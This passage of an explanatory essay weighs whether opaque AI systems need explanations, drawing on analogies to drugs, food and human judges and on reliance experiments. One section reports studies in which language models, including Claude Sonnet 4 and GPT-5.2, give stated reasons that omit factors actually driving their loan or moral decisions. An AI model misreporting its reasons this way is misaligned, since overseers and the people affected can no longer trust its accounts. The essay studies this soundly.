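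London draws the opposite lesson from the same failures. About nine in ten drugs that enter development are never approved, which he takes as evidence that theories of disease are of little use. Both views may be right, because a theory can be too weak to show that a drug works and still help researchers choose which few of a thousand candidates to test.

Ratti and Zuchowski, in *Can We Test AI Like We Test Drugs?*, argue that AI's similarity to drugs doesn't guarantee that the same tests will work for it. Knowledge of drugs often has three weaknesses, which AI shares: it consists of associations, it lacks a supporting theory, and nobody can follow the mechanism. Randomised trials, which assign patients to treatments by chance, can still establish that a drug works. But they succeed despite these weaknesses, and people know this only from long experience with drugs. Ratti and Zuchowski conclude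 that the analogy is *generative*, meaning that it suggests a method worth adapting without predicting the result.

### What makes up for an unknown mechanism

A drug helps only under certain conditions. Lithium, for example, is poisonous at doses not far above the useful ones, so doctors measure its level in the patient's blood. Trials and the research around them determine the dose, the timing, which patients should take the drug and what benefit to expect. Ratti and Zuchowski call this package an *intervention ensemble*, a term from earlier work by London and Jonathan Kimmelman. With it, doctors have reason to think that the drug works under the stated conditions and can check whether a new patient meets them, even if they don't know the drug's mechanism.

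They propose a similar package for AI, which would specify who should use the system, on what equipment and with what data, how well it performs and by which measure, and what its output is for. A program that developers tested as one source of advice among several might not be safe if a hospital let it decide alone. London's rule that systems should be restricted to tested tasks has the same aim.

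Trials of this kind are possible. In a study of breast cancer screening, researchers randomly assigned 80,033 women to have their scans read by two people or by one person with AI support. In the first results, published in 2023, the two groups had similar rates of cancer detection, and the AI group required much less work from staff.

Trials of medical AI are rare. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires the maker of a new drug to show that it is safe and effective, usually in large randomised trials. The maker of a medical AI program can usually get clearance by showing that it is "substantially equivalent" to an earlier device, which may never have gone through a trial either. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched for evidence on every AI device the FDA had authorised by December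 2025. They could link only 34 of the 1,357 to a registered trial. Three of these trials mainly tested whether patients fared better, for example by living longer or avoiding a stroke. Most of the others measured accuracy or something similar.

Abulibdeh and colleagues probably missed some testing, since they relied on public registers and on links in FDA documents. *FDA Approval of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Devices in Radiology* used the documents that companies had submitted and found prospective testing for 33 of 717 radiology devices, whereas Abulibdeh and colleagues found registered trials for only 3 of 1,059. Even the higher figure is under 5 percent. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found randomised trials for six of 691 devices. Abulibdeh and colleagues didn't compare AI with other medical devices, so the lack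 of testing may be a general fault in how the United States regulates devices.

Drugs and AI devices are both monitored after release. Manufacturers of AI devices have to report problems to the FDA. Abulibdeh and colleagues cite an analysis of 950 devices, which found that 6 percent were involved in recalls, nearly half of them within a year of clearance. AI probably needs closer monitoring than drugs do, because a company may replace its program before a trial of the old version ends, while a drug like lithium stays the same from one pharmacy or year to the next.

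A program that had gone through everything a modern drug goes through would have a good claim to the same trust, but very few have. London asks for such trials, so this is a criticism of current practice and not of London. Still, people can't defend a typical medical AI product by comparing it to aspirin. The bank's model has even less evidence to support it, because the bank has tried it only on past loans.

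### Taking a drug and choosing one

Medicines also differ from many AI systems in a way that better trials would not change. *Black-box assisted medical decisions* advises physicians to avoid straightforward uses of opaque AI, and treats the example of lithium as the best objection to this advice. Blackman and Veerapen (2025), in *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, quote the reply. A physician who prescribes lithium doesn't know how it works, but she knows why she chose it for this patient. If the patient were from an age group barely represented in the trials, she could take that into account. A physician who follows an opaque system's recommendation doesn't know what the recommendation was based on.

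Blackman and Veerapen answer that she can compare the patient with the people in the system's training data, just as she would with the people in a drug trial. That deals with the example of age, provided that the developer publishes the data's make-up. It doesn't help if the system recommended lithium because of an error in the patient's notes. The physician would catch that mistake in her own reasoning but can't see it in the system's. (London would say that physicians' judgments are often opaque as well, but that compares AI with human minds, not with medicines.)

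The comparison with medicines works better for some medical AI systems than for others. A program that finds tumours on scans is like a laboratory test, whose result the physician weighs with everything else she knows. The comparison is weaker for a program that chooses the treatment, because medicines don't make that choice and physicians normally give reasons for it.

### What people want from bread

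In *On Explainable AI, Trade Secrets, and Bread*, Tigard describes a bakery where he regularly buys bread without knowing exactly how the baker makes it. If he asked about the ingredients and oven temperature, the baker might well refuse to answer, because the recipe helps keep the bakery in business and society protects it as a trade secret. Tigard accepts this as long as the bakery follows health and safety codes and allergen rules. He then asks why people demand explanations from the makers of AI but not from bakers.

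Tigard thinks AI differs from bread because people agree on what they want from bread, so regulators know what the rules should achieve. People haven't agreed on what they want from AI, or on whether they want it at all in areas such as warfare and healthcare. Tigard sees the demand for explainable AI as an opportunity to work this out. Another possible difference is that AI can do great harm, for example by causing someone to lose a job or a loan, but Tigard doesn't think this is enough, because a careless baker can also harm his customers, perhaps more directly.

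The bakery example involves secrecy rather than complexity. The baker knows his recipe and could show it to an inspector, but the bank can't show an inspector how its model works if nobody knows. Tigard's answer also supports a different kind of openness from the one most guidelines recommend. If people disagree about whether banks should use AI to judge applicants, learning how the model combines its figures won't help them much. They need to know what the bank uses the model for, who benefits and who loses. People also disagree more about credit models than about programs used to find tumours.

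### How a product was made and how it works

People also agree less about food than Tigard suggests. Two eggs may look and taste the same, but a shopper who thinks cages are cruel can't decide whether to buy one until she knows whether the hen was caged. Other shoppers want to know whether children harvested the cocoa in their chocolate, or whether meat is kosher. Someone with a nut allergy has to know whether a loaf contains nuts, but not how nut proteins set off her immune system. These people need to know about *production*, meaning what went into the product and how its makers treated others, but not about *mechanism*, meaning how the product has its effects.

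| Product | Production | Mechanism |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Egg | Whether the hens lived in cages | Why the white turns solid when it cooks |
| Bread | Whether it contains nuts, what the bakery pays its staff | How yeast makes the dough rise |
| Lithium | How pure the tablets are, whether trial patients gave consent | How it steadies mood |
| Loan model | Whose records the developer used, who labelled them and for what pay | How the figures combine into 30 percent |

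A model's opacity hides only how it works. Its developer can still say where the data came from, whether the people in it agreed to this use and how the developer treated the workers who labelled the data. These facts can count against a system even if it works perfectly. A hospital might refuse to buy an accurate diagnostic program because its maker had taken patients' scans without permission.

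Knowing how a system was made can also help people predict its mistakes. Amazon's hiring program, for example, learned from applications that came mostly from men. Blackman and Veerapen argue that when a model fails in a new setting, its quality and training data are to blame, and that open development would reveal this better than explanations of its outputs. One of the papers they quote describes a program for detecting diabetic eye disease that beat expert ophthalmologists during training. At a hospital in Thailand, it couldn't grade many of the images because of poor lighting. People could not have predicted the lighting problem from an account of how the program combined pixels, but they might have from a description of the training photographs.

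Sometimes this isn't enough. Ratti and Zuchowski discuss a program that learned to recognise COVID-19 from symptoms such as loss of smell. Some of these symptoms became less common as the virus mutated. A careful doctor would be suspicious of the program because its data was old, but she would have to know which symptoms it relied on to predict whether it would misdiagnose patients with a new variant. Retesting the program would also reveal the problem, but only after people had caught the new variant.

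Shoppers can't check most facts about production themselves, so they rely on others to do it. Organic food is a standard example of a *credence good*, one whose quality the buyer can't determine beforehand. Sapienza (2022), in *Explanations in Risk Analysis*, describes how the European Union organised this reliance. After crises such as mad cow disease, it assigned risk assessment to independent scientists. The European Food Safety Authority now gives scientific opinions, and the European Commission decides what to allow. A 2018 review of EU food law found that people had little trust in the system, partly because they couldn't see how the authority evaluated the studies companies submitted. A 2019 regulation aimed to make risk assessment more open by releasing the data and documents behind it, except for confidential parts.

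The EU responded to distrust by making the safety evidence public, though companies could still keep genuine trade secrets. Few shoppers will read a toxicology file, but independent scientists can, and they may notice something the authority missed. A bank could similarly let outside statisticians examine its model's test results and the data behind them, even if nobody could explain the model. The reform shows that lawmakers thought trust required access to the evidence, but a rise in trust afterwards would better support that view.

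Sapienza would go further when the scientists who assess risks use machine learning. EU food law follows the *precautionary principle*, under which uncertainty about a serious threat is no reason to delay protective measures. He would count a model's opacity as part of that uncertainty, so officials might have to make the most cautious decision, such as keeping a product off the market. This is sensible if the model has had few tests, but an opaque model doesn't always leave much uncertainty. One that had correctly predicted the toxicity of hundreds of new substances would leave less doubt than the hope that vitamins would prevent lung cancer, even though the reasoning behind that hope was easy to understand.

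### Systems that judge people or act on their own

People accept bridges, bread and aspirin without an explanation of how they work, but these things aren't used to choose between people, as the loan model is. That acceptance is therefore weak evidence of what a bank owes someone it turned away because of its model. The loan model is more like a barrier on a bridge that lifts for some drivers and stays down for others, for reasons nobody knows. The engineer's calculations still show that the bridge is safe, but they don't explain why a particular driver can't cross.

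Sparrow and Hatherley (2019), in *The promise and perils of AI in medicine*, accept the comparison with aspirin and lithium as long as only medical outcomes matter. They think it fails when other things matter too. Patients want to decide according to their own values, and an opaque recommendation may hide value judgments. When a system affects who gets treatment, they argue, respect for people requires reasons they could accept or at least recognise as relevant. *“Just” accuracy?* similarly argues that procedural fairness requires explainability when AI allocates medical resources.

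These objections show that the analogies leave such cases open, but not yet that settling them requires knowing how the system works. The driver at the barrier might be satisfied with a rule, such as no lorries over 20 tonnes, if the town could prove that the barrier followed it.

Systems that act on their own raise a different problem. Worden points out that a locomotive is a complex machine but runs on rails, so the engineers who assess its safety can ignore streets, fields and beaches. A pill is similarly limited, since it acts in the body of one person who has taken a known dose. An AI agent that can send messages, spend money and run other programs has no such limits unless someone builds them. It meets situations that its testers never thought of, including some created by its own earlier actions. People may also search for inputs that make it misbehave, and random tests are weak evidence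 about cases that an attacker selects. Blackman and Veerapen reject most arguments for requiring explanations in medicine, but they find the case against opaque systems compelling when the systems are autonomous.

Worden proposes enclosing the neural network in a second system that people understand and that can veto any of the network's actions. Engineers could then show that the combined system was safe without knowing how the network worked. But Worden accepts that the second system would have to predict effects on people as well as on physical objects, and nobody has a theory of human behaviour as good as the theory of bridges. Simpler limits are easier to trust. For example, a bank can cap an agent's spending and prevent it from refusing anyone a loan without knowing how the agent makes its choices.

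## Whether AI is held to a stricter standard than people

If the bank stopped using its model, a loan officer would judge the applicant instead, and nobody can follow what happens in his brain either. He might tell her that she has too much debt, without knowing how much her accent or clothes influenced him. People usually accept such an answer from a person. The philosopher John Zerilli and three colleagues argue in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019) that demanding more of a machine is a double standard.

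Zerilli and colleagues support a right to explanations, but they object to the idea that an explanation should reveal a system's workings. They criticize, for example, a 2018 report by a committee of the British House of Lords, which said that nobody should use AI for decisions with a substantial impact on someone's life unless the system could give "a full and satisfactory explanation" of them. If a full explanation includes how the decision-maker works internally, no judge or doctor could meet this standard.

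### The reasons people give each other

Zerilli and colleagues use the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between three ways of explaining behaviour. A physical explanation is about what something is made of, a design explanation is about how its parts work together, and an intentional explanation is about beliefs and desires. If Mary stays at home on Saturday night, her friends want an intentional explanation, such as that she is saving for a house and spent too much last week. *Deep opacity and AI* (2025) similarly holds that someone whose credit card application fails wants a justification, and that people ask for "justification to an extent" rather than full transparency.

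Intentional explanations are short and name only the one or two considerations that mattered most. Zerilli and colleagues think AI systems can offer something equivalent, such as a list of the factors that counted for and against an applicant, or a statement of what would have changed the result. For example, an insurer might tell a driver that she would have qualified for its cheapest policy if she had driven less at night.

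People can sincerely give false reasons for their choices. In one experiment, the psychologist Petter Johansson and colleagues showed people pairs of photographs and asked which face was more attractive. The researchers then secretly switched the photographs, handed each person the one they had rejected, and asked why they had chosen it. Most people didn't notice the switch and gave reasons for a choice they hadn't made.

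People also overestimate how well they understand each other's decisions. In *The Human Black-Box*, Bonezzi, Ostinelli and Melzner (2022) asked people to rate, from 1 to 7, how well they understood the way a judge or an algorithm assesses whether a defendant will reoffend. Some had to explain the process in detail first. Other groups did the same for recruiters and radiologists.

| Decision-maker | Average rating without explaining first | Average rating after explaining |
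| --- | --- | --- |
| Judge | 5.35 | 3.22 |
| Algorithm assessing defendants | 3.96 | 3.03 |
| Recruiter | 5.92 | 3.74 |
| Algorithm assessing job applicants | 4.15 | 2.94 |
| Radiologist | 4.69 | 2.94 |
| Algorithm reading scans | 3.17 | 2.61 |

Having to explain the process lowered participants' ratings of their own understanding more for human decisions than for algorithmic ones. Bonezzi and colleagues think this is partly because people imagine how they would decide themselves and assume that a judge does much the same. When participants were first asked to describe how they differed from a radiologist, their overconfidence shrank by about two-thirds. These results support the suspicion that people overestimate how well they understand human decisions. But they don't show that judges and algorithms are equally hard to understand, because the ratings measure only how well people think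 they understand.

The explanation a person gives for a choice can affect their later choices even if it is false. In a follow-up to the experiment with photographs, people who chose again later tended to pick the face they had defended, not the one they had originally preferred. Philosophers use the term *mindshaping* for the way people make themselves fit what they say about themselves. A recruiter who says he rejected someone for lack of experience will face complaints if he hires someone with less experience next week, so he has a reason to apply the same rule in future. A post hoc explanation of the loan model does not change how the model works, so if the explanation wrongly cites the applicant's debts, the model will go on using her postcode.

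### A defence of the stricter standard

The philosophers Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh answered Zerilli and colleagues in 2022. They start from the shared premise that important decisions should be as transparent as people can reasonably make them. Engineers can inspect and change an algorithm's design far more easily than anyone can inspect or change a brain. They also chose that design, so they are responsible for it in a way that nobody is responsible for the design of a loan officer. Günther and Kasirzadeh conclude that algorithms should be held to a stricter standard by default, though the drawbacks can sometimes outweigh the reasons for it.

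Their example is the crash of Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 Max, which killed 189 people. A faulty sensor reported the wrong angle to an automatic system that adjusted the plane's angle, and the system pushed the nose down. An intentional explanation would be that the system "believed" the plane was climbing and "decided" to correct this. That explanation leaves out the fact investigators most needed to know, that the design let a single broken sensor cause a disaster.

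The example shows that an intentional explanation is sometimes not enough to find and repair a fault, but it doesn't show that every passenger or loan applicant is owed an explanation of how the system was designed. Engineers could also understand the part of the system that failed, unlike the workings of the bank's model.

Günther and Kasirzadeh's other argument concerns models that don't use human concepts. For example, a neural network might detect dogs in photographs by combining the colour values of pixels in a formula that matches nothing people have a word for. Nobody could then say what the network "believes" about dogs, so no intentional explanation would be available. Günther and Kasirzadeh infer that people must fall back on design explanations, and so on a stricter standard. But a list of weights wouldn't help a refused loan applicant understand the decision. If a lending model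 works like this, the better objection is that it fails the ordinary standard, because it can't provide even the kind of reason that people expect from a loan officer.

### Differences that might justify it

Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, accepts that people are as opaque as AI, but argues that their opacity is safer. Human brains evolved slowly and in similar environments, so the hidden processes in one person are much like those in another. AI systems change quickly and learn from very different data. A human judge will not pursue a harmless-sounding goal without limit, as an AI system does in the well-known example of turning the universe into paper clips. Hill's more everyday worry is that AI will invent new forms of racism and new ways to hide them.

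Some evidence suggests that AI systems have different biases from people. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (2026) tested 29 language models, which are AI systems that produce text, on 177 occupations. The models favoured female and Black candidates and penalised disabled ones, whereas decades of experiments on human employers have found discrimination against Black candidates. Someone who knew only how people discriminate would have looked for the wrong pattern. This supports Hill's claim that experience with people is a poor guide to AI. But the researchers found the pattern by comparing the models' decisions, so unfamiliar biases are mainly a reason for more testing.

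A single system can also repeat its mistakes everywhere. Zerilli and colleagues reply that a supreme court's rulings bind a whole country too, and that higher stakes call for higher standards whoever decides. This concedes much of the point, since a model that judges a million applicants should then meet a higher standard than an officer who judges a few hundred. There is also a difference in how errors combine. Suppose an applicant deserves a loan and tries five banks, each with a 10 percent chance of wrongly refusing her. If the banks make their mistakes independently, all five will refuse her once in 100,000 times. If they all use the same model, it will happen once in ten. (Real loan officers share some prejudices, so the true contrast is smaller.)

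A weaker reason to hold AI to a stricter standard is that an algorithm can't be blamed and punished for bad decisions, whereas people can lose their jobs or go to prison. Zerilli and colleagues answer that people need such threats because, unlike machines, they can be tempted. They overlook another purpose of blame, which is to make someone put things right. But the bank and the developer can be held liable for what the model does, and that doesn't require anyone to know how it works.

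The ability to answer questions matters more directly to the refused applicant. She can ask a loan officer whether he noticed that her debt was a student loan, and he may realise that he hadn't and change his mind. The conversation can correct the decision even if his first answer was a rationalisation. She can't have that conversation with the loan model, which only gives her a number.

### Trusting experts

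Experts may be a better comparison for AI than ordinary people. Ross (2022), in *AI and the expert*, points out that people rely on experts whose reasoning they couldn't follow even if the experts explained it. A family that leaves home because meteorologists predict a hurricane acts responsibly without understanding the forecast. Ross proposes treating some opaque AI systems the same way.

Ross takes the conditions for deferring to an expert from the philosopher John Hardwig. A layperson may defer if she hasn't done the reasoning herself, isn't able to do it, and can't assess the expert's evidence. Ross adapts them to AI as follows:

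1. Neither people nor transparent models have done the task on the scale intended for the opaque model.
2. Transparent models can't in practice do it.
3. Nobody can explain the opaque model satisfactorily in the time available.

People who meet these conditions need to defer, but they still need a way to decide whom to trust. Laypeople rely on institutions that license experts and can revoke those licences, on a long record of success, and on agreement among experts who trained separately. Ross thinks AI could have equivalents of all three.

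Licensing seems the easiest to copy, and standards bodies have begun work on it. A track record takes time to build. Ross tentatively suggests measuring an AI system's experience in epochs (passes through its training data) instead of years. Epochs are a poor substitute, because a system that goes through the same data a thousand times hasn't faced a thousand new situations. Agreement among models is better evidence if they learned from different data, as Ross recommends. In the pneumonia project, several kinds of models all linked asthma to a lower risk of death, because they had learned from the same records.

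The public relies on experts to understand radiology, as it does for bridges. Radiologists can follow each other's reasoning when they decide whom to license, and even their hunches often go back to rules that they once learned consciously and that their teachers could defend. Whoever licenses an opaque model has to rely on its results.

Ross would still not approve every reliable model. Before using an opaque system that could seriously affect people's welfare, users should ask whether a transparent process could do the task as accurately and fairly. They should also ask whether the benefits of success outweigh the harms of failing and of not attempting the task. The bank would have trouble showing that no transparent process could do as well, since people and simpler models have assessed loans for decades. An opaque system would be easier to justify for forecasting a threat to the world's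 food supply.

### Raising the standard for people

Another way to remove a double standard is to ask more of people, as the philosophers Fleur Jongepier and Esther Keymolen do. They imagine an overworked doctor who phones a patient, tells her she has a heart problem and needs surgery, and explains nothing. The patient has as much reason to complain as she would if a machine had done the same. Their *symmetry thesis* is that a decision is problematic because of its content and justification, regardless of who or what made it.

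Jongepier and Keymolen derive a general right to explanation from *deliberative agency*, a person's ability to make and carry out plans for her own reasons. The patient can't decide whether to have the operation, refuse it or see another doctor unless she knows why the doctor recommends it. They compare not telling her with lying to her, because either can stop her from making a real choice. The right applies only if the missing knowledge matters to something central in her life and some person or institution is responsible for providing it. A driver who doesn't know that a roundabout is closed has no such right.

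On the symmetry thesis, the demand for explanations of AI needs no special justification, because the same demand applies to people. Vaassen accepts that the argument from planning applies to both, since a hiring committee that hides its criteria obstructs applicants as much as a program does. Vredenburgh's right to an explanation likewise covers institutions whether or not they use AI. The symmetry thesis therefore accepts Zerilli and colleagues' premise that the standard should be the same, but uses it to criticize current practice. Bonezzi and colleagues note that judges, recruiters and physicians often give no explanation and have no general duty to give one, but if Jongepier and Keymolen are right, many of them should explain their decisions.

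This would take a lot of work, since a recruiter with 300 applicants for one job would have to give reasons to 299 of them, at least where the job was important enough to their lives. Jongepier and Keymolen's standard is more modest than the one in the House of Lords report. They want the people behind the machine to give reasons, not a list of causes. The bank could easily say why it uses the model and why it refuses risky borrowers. But Jongepier and Keymolen also think a person should learn why she fits the profile that led to the decision, and the bank's staff can't tell the applicant that unless they know something about what determined her estimate.

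### Systems that state their reasons

A bank could now give the application to a language model, which would write out the reasons for its decision and answer the applicant's questions. If stated reasons are what matter, this seems to remove the most important difference between the loan model and the loan officer.

The reasons an AI model gives for a decision often leave out a factor that affected it. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on decisions about loans, job interviews and university places. It compared pairs of applications that were meant to differ in one respect, looking for differences that changed the decision but seldom appeared in the model's reasons. One model, Claude Sonnet 4, approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often than applicants from the majority religion, but cited religion in only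 12.4 percent of the cases where the decision changed. In one pair, it rejected an applicant, citing a high debt-to-income ratio, but approved an applicant with the same finances and a different religion, saying that creditworthiness outweighed the ratio. This looks much like the way people rationalise their decisions.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, found more to trust. They reasoned that if an explanation reflects how a model decides, it should help an observer predict the model's decisions in similar cases. They tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of cases, such as two heart patients who differed in one or two respects. Other models predicted the second decision, with and without seeing the explanation of the first. The measure was the share of mistaken predictions that explanations removed:

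gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

A rise in accuracy from 80 to 86 percent, for example, is a gain of 6/20, or 30 percent. The models' gains ranged from 11 to 37 percent. The models' own explanations also helped slightly more than those written by other models that had given the same answer.

Mayne and colleagues take this as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) denies that models have access to the processes that produce their outputs. Both could be partly right, because a model might guess its own reasons well without that access. Its guess would draw on the same tendencies that shaped the output, as when people imagine how someone similar to them would decide.

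Between 5 and 15 percent of the explanations misled every predictor. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should go straight on and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to go straight on, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women changed places, it chose to swerve and kill the men. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) found that larger models explained themselves more faithfully, but that some prompts made explanations more convincing and less faithful.

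None of these experiments gave people and models the same test, so they don't show whether a loan officer's reasons are more accurate than a model's. They do make it harder to defend a stricter standard for AI by saying that people can give reasons and machines can't. One remaining argument for it may be that people can hold the officer to what he said last week, whereas a language model that judges each application separately may cite a different principle each time, like the second model in Justifiable AI.

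### A human with the model's features

If a human loan officer were otherwise identical to the original loan model, every bank in the country would rely on her. She would predict defaults better than her colleagues, make strange mistakes that none of them would make, and answer every question about a refusal with "30 percent". Few applicants would be satisfied with this just because she was human.

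Her influence and her strange mistakes would justify checking her record more strictly than anyone else's, but not scanning her brain. Her silence bears most directly on the moral claim, because even if her record were excellent, a refused applicant would have nothing to dispute or plan around. A colleague with the power to overrule her could address much of this problem by finding out what usually affects her estimates and explaining it to applicants.

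## Whether an accurate system leads to good decisions without explanations

A person who can overrule an accurate predictor may reject its correct estimates and accept its wrong ones. This matters for AI because in most high-stakes uses the system only advises and a person makes the final decision. The European Union's AI Act, for example, requires human oversight of high-risk systems. If a loan officer can depart from a model's estimates, the bank's decisions may be more or less accurate than the model.

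Buijsman uses this gap to argue against the view that tested results are enough. A more accurate system leads to better decisions only if people follow it when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong. Buijsman argues that people find this hard when they get only an output and an accuracy score. If so, even someone who cares only about results has a reason to want explanations. The argument holds only if people use accurate opaque systems badly and explanations would help them do better.

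### How people use accurate advice

One of Buijsman's main examples comes from Schemmer, Kuehl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*. They asked about 200 people to judge whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake. For each review, participants answered, saw a program's answer and could then change their own. They earned a small bonus for each correct decision. The program's overall accuracy was 86 percent, but participants who saw its answers without explanations were right 55.5 percent of the time before the advice and 53.9 percent after it. Buijsman argues that the program's accuracy made no difference because these participants kept their own answer in 72 percent of disagreements.

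The experiment's design undermines part of this diagnosis. To study reactions to bad advice as well as good, the researchers chose eight reviews that the program had classified correctly and eight that it had misclassified, so anyone who always followed it would have scored 50 percent. They also didn't tell participants how accurate the program was. The small drop in accuracy therefore doesn't show that people make poor use of advice from a program that is right 86 percent of the time.

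The 72 percent figure also covers only the disagreements in which the participant was right. In those cases, people gave up their correct answer 28 percent of the time. When the program was right and they were wrong, they switched 30 percent of the time. In other words, they could hardly tell good advice from bad. Suppose that people who are right 55 percent of the time behaved this way with an ordinary mix of reviews, and that they and the program made their mistakes independently:

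- Good advice corrects a wrong answer: 0.45 × 0.86 × 0.296 ≈ 0.115
- Bad advice spoils a right answer: 0.55 × 0.14 × 0.281 ≈ 0.022

Their accuracy would rise from 55 to about 64 percent. That is a real improvement, but 64 percent is still far below the program's 86 percent, so Buijsman is right that a system's accuracy doesn't simply carry over to the decisions people make with it.

People can also pay too little attention because a system is good. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua (2022) hired 181 professional recruiters to assess 44 job applications each and pick out the applicants with strong mathematical ability. The applications came from an international survey that had tested people's skills, so Dell'Acqua could check every decision against a test score. Some recruiters worked alone. The others had help from an AI system that was right about 75 percent, 85 percent or more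 than 99 percent of the time, and they were told which. The results below cover the last 32 applications, after a practice period, and leave out 19 recruiters who failed an attention check.

| Help from AI | Correct decisions | Score weighted by confidence (1 to 10) | Seconds per application |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 72.3% | 7.08 | 20 |
| 75% accurate | 75.4% | 7.37 | 30 |
| 85% accurate | 74.4% | 7.16 | 19 |
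| Over 99% accurate | 84.8% | 7.84 | 19 |

This experiment does not prove that recruiters did worse with the better system, though people often cite it as proof. The difference in correct decisions between the 75 and 85 percent accurate systems was one percentage point, which could easily be chance (p ≈ 0.5). Recruiters with the weaker system did more clearly better only on a score that also counted their confidence, and that result was borderline (p between 0.05 and 0.06). They also spent about 11 seconds longer on each application. This difference was much clearer, and it fits Dell'Acqua's theory that good advice makes people stop looking for themselves.

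The bottom row of the table shows that recruiters who knew their system was almost never wrong still overruled it in about 15 percent of cases, and nearly all of those decisions were mistakes. They relied on it too little, even though they spent no more time than recruiters without help.

Telling people how accurate a system is has only a modest effect on how often they follow it. In a 2019 experiment that Buijsman cites, participants agreed with a model 81 percent of the time when told it was 95 percent accurate, and 75 percent of the time when told it was 60 percent accurate. Buijsman also cites a study of 758 management consultants, in which those who used GPT-4 to solve a business problem gave answers 23 percent worse than those who worked without it. A short training session made the decline larger. Newer models might solve that problem easily, but users can still make the consultants'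 mistake of trusting a system beyond what it can do if they don't know its limits.

### Whether explanations improve reliance

These experiments support the first half of Buijsman's argument. The second half requires people to decide better with advice and an explanation than with advice alone. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined the results of experiments with 4,589 participants. XAI stands for explainable AI, which here means methods that explain a model's outputs. On average, people did better with an AI system and explanations than with no support, but the explanations added little to the benefit of the AI's advice. Studies with a higher risk of bias tended to report larger gains, and the type of explanation made no significant difference.

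Results in medicine are similar. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a review, found 13 studies of whether explanations changed how well clinicians performed with AI. Explanations improved performance in five, made no difference in six and worsened it in two. In one of the more careful experiments, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans under three conditions. They were right 82.5 percent of the time alone, 87.7 percent with the AI's prediction, and 88.5 percent when they also saw which parts of the scan had influenced it. The gain from adding this explanation was too small to distinguish from chance. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, which describes this experiment, rated only eight of the studies it reviewed, or 16 percent, as having a low risk of bias.

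In the hotel experiment, explanations made people more willing to accept correct advice but no better at resisting wrong advice. A second group, which saw the words that had influenced the program most, switched to correct advice in 39 percent of cases, compared with 30 percent for the group without explanations. That greater willingness explains why the second group gained 2.5 points from the advice while the other group lost 1.6. This suggests that the near-zero average does not hide an improvement in spotting errors, offset by slower acceptance of good advice.

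*When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, an experiment published in November 2026, found much the same. Explanations in ordinary language raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 or 3.8 percentage points, depending on how the system presented its advice. But people overruled wrong advice 40.0 percent of the time without explanations and 37.7 percent with them, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers warn against reading the overall gain as evidence that explanations help people tell right advice from wrong. Making people more willing to follow a system is useful if it is nearly always right, but a bank could do that with a reassuring slogan instead of an explanation.

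A persuasive explanation can also lead people to trust a system when its advice is wrong. *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* calls this the "white box paradox". But the review of medical studies found two in which clinicians appropriately trusted a system less after it had explained incorrect advice.

### Explanations that people can check

Buijsman acknowledges that most experiments found little benefit from explanations, but argues that they didn't test real understanding. In several of them, people who saw explanations were no better at predicting what the system would do with a new case, which someone who understands the system should be able to do. On this reading, the explanation methods failed to explain the systems, so the experiments show little about what happens when people do understand them.

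This reply is reasonable, but it weakens the practical argument. A hospital that bought one of these explanation tools because of Buijsman's argument would be buying the kind that had failed. Researchers would have to test better explanations to show that they improve decisions.

Buijsman points to a few encouraging results. In two studies, researchers designed explanations for a particular task to make the answer easier to check, and people relied less on wrong advice and did better overall. In a third, by Nicolas Spatola, a chatbot helped people with reasoning puzzles. People who saw only its answers came to rely on it more than people who also saw explanations. When the chatbot began to make more mistakes, people relied on it as much as before, so those who had depended on it most did worst.

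The difference may lie in how much work an explanation saves. Highlighted words show what influenced the hotel program, but a reader who doesn't know which words are typical of fake reviews can't use them to check its answer. Suppose instead that a lending system warns that an applicant's salary appears twice in her file and gives the two page numbers. The loan officer can look at both pages in a minute and see whether there is a mistake, without knowing how the system detected it.

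*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports that participants who trusted the system more used its explanations more often, while those who used the underlying evidence tended to trust the system less. This is a correlation, so it doesn't show that reading the evidence made anyone more critical. People who were already suspicious may have consulted the evidence for that reason.

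Other information may help users more than an explanation does. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) reanalysed an earlier experiment with hotel reviews. People who saw the program's accuracy were better than people who saw a heat map of influential words at telling when its judgment would beat their own. This supports London, who wants users to know how a system performs. But even people who saw the accuracy figure fell well short of ideal reliance, as the 2019 experiment would suggest.

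### Why doctors might do better with a less accurate system

Doctors could avoid the weaknesses of added explanations by using a model they can follow directly. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2023), in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*, argue that such a system may be better for patients even if it is less accurate. Their first reason is that doctors may refuse to use an opaque system, which would then help nobody. Even if the doctors' reluctance is a prejudice, a developer who wants patients to benefit has to take it into account.

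The second reason is that doctors may be right to prefer the interpretable system. Research on *algorithm aversion*, the tendency to reject an algorithm's advice even after it has performed well, finds that it is especially common among experts and people who have seen the algorithm make a mistake, and when the algorithm seems opaque. Some doctors also want something other than a verdict. In one study, a pathologist said that an AI system only had to point out suspicious areas of an image and didn't "have to be very accurate", because the pathologist would examine them anyway. A doctor who uses a system this way may benefit more from knowing why it marked an area than from a slightly lower error rate.

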